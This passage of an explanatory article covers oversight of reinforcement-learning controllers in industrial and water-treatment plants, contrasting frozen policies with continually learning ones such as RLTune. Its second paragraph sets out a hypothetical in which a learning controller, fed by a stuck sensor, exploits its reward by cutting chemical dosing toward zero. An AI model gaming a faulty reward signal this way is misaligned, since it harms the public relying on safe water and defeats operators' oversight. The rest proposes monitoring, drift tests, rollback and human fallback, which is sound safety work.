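At Yokkaichi, people decide when the policy changes. Engineers prepare a new version, and staff can return to the current one if it disappoints. RLCore, which sells software to water utilities, launched RLTune in June 2026. RLTune, by contrast, keeps learning in the live plant while working alongside the existing controls. RLCore claims that it reduces chemical and energy use by 15 to 25 per cent, according to Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune*.

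Continual learning suits water treatment because the incoming water changes with storms and seasons, but it also creates a new way to fail. Suppose a plant adds a chemical that makes dirt clump together, and the controller gets more reward for using less of it as long as the treated water stays clear. If the sensor that measures cloudiness sticks at a good value, a frozen policy keeps giving the dose it learned for that reading, which may be somewhat wrong. A policy that keeps learning tries a slightly lower dose and, because the reading stays good, continues to lower it toward zero, the best dose according to its data.

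With a frozen policy, staff mainly need to monitor whether the plant still behaves as it did in the simulator. Suppose the simulator's predictions of a liquid level are normally off by about 1 percentage point, as often too high as too low. The average of 100 independent errors should then be within about 0.2 percentage points of zero. An average of 0.4 points would be strong evidence that something has changed, such as a sensor or a heat exchanger clogged with deposits. Staff also need to know when readings leave the range covered in training and how often operators take over.

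A policy that keeps learning needs all of these checks, and staff must also monitor its data and how it changes. Laboratory samples would expose the stuck sensor, and a minimum dose in the existing controls would limit the damage. Engineers could track changes in the policy by running it every night on the same thousand recorded situations and looking for doses that differ by more than 10 per cent from those of the last approved version. They would also have to keep that version ready to restore.

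Both kinds of policy need a fallback that works. Staff at Yokkaichi said they had no worries about the AI because they could stop it and return to normal operation. For these two valves, normal operation meant that experienced people set them by hand, and ENEOS Materials says it uses AI partly because such people are retiring. The fallback will weaken as they leave, unless their successors regularly practise running the column without the policy.
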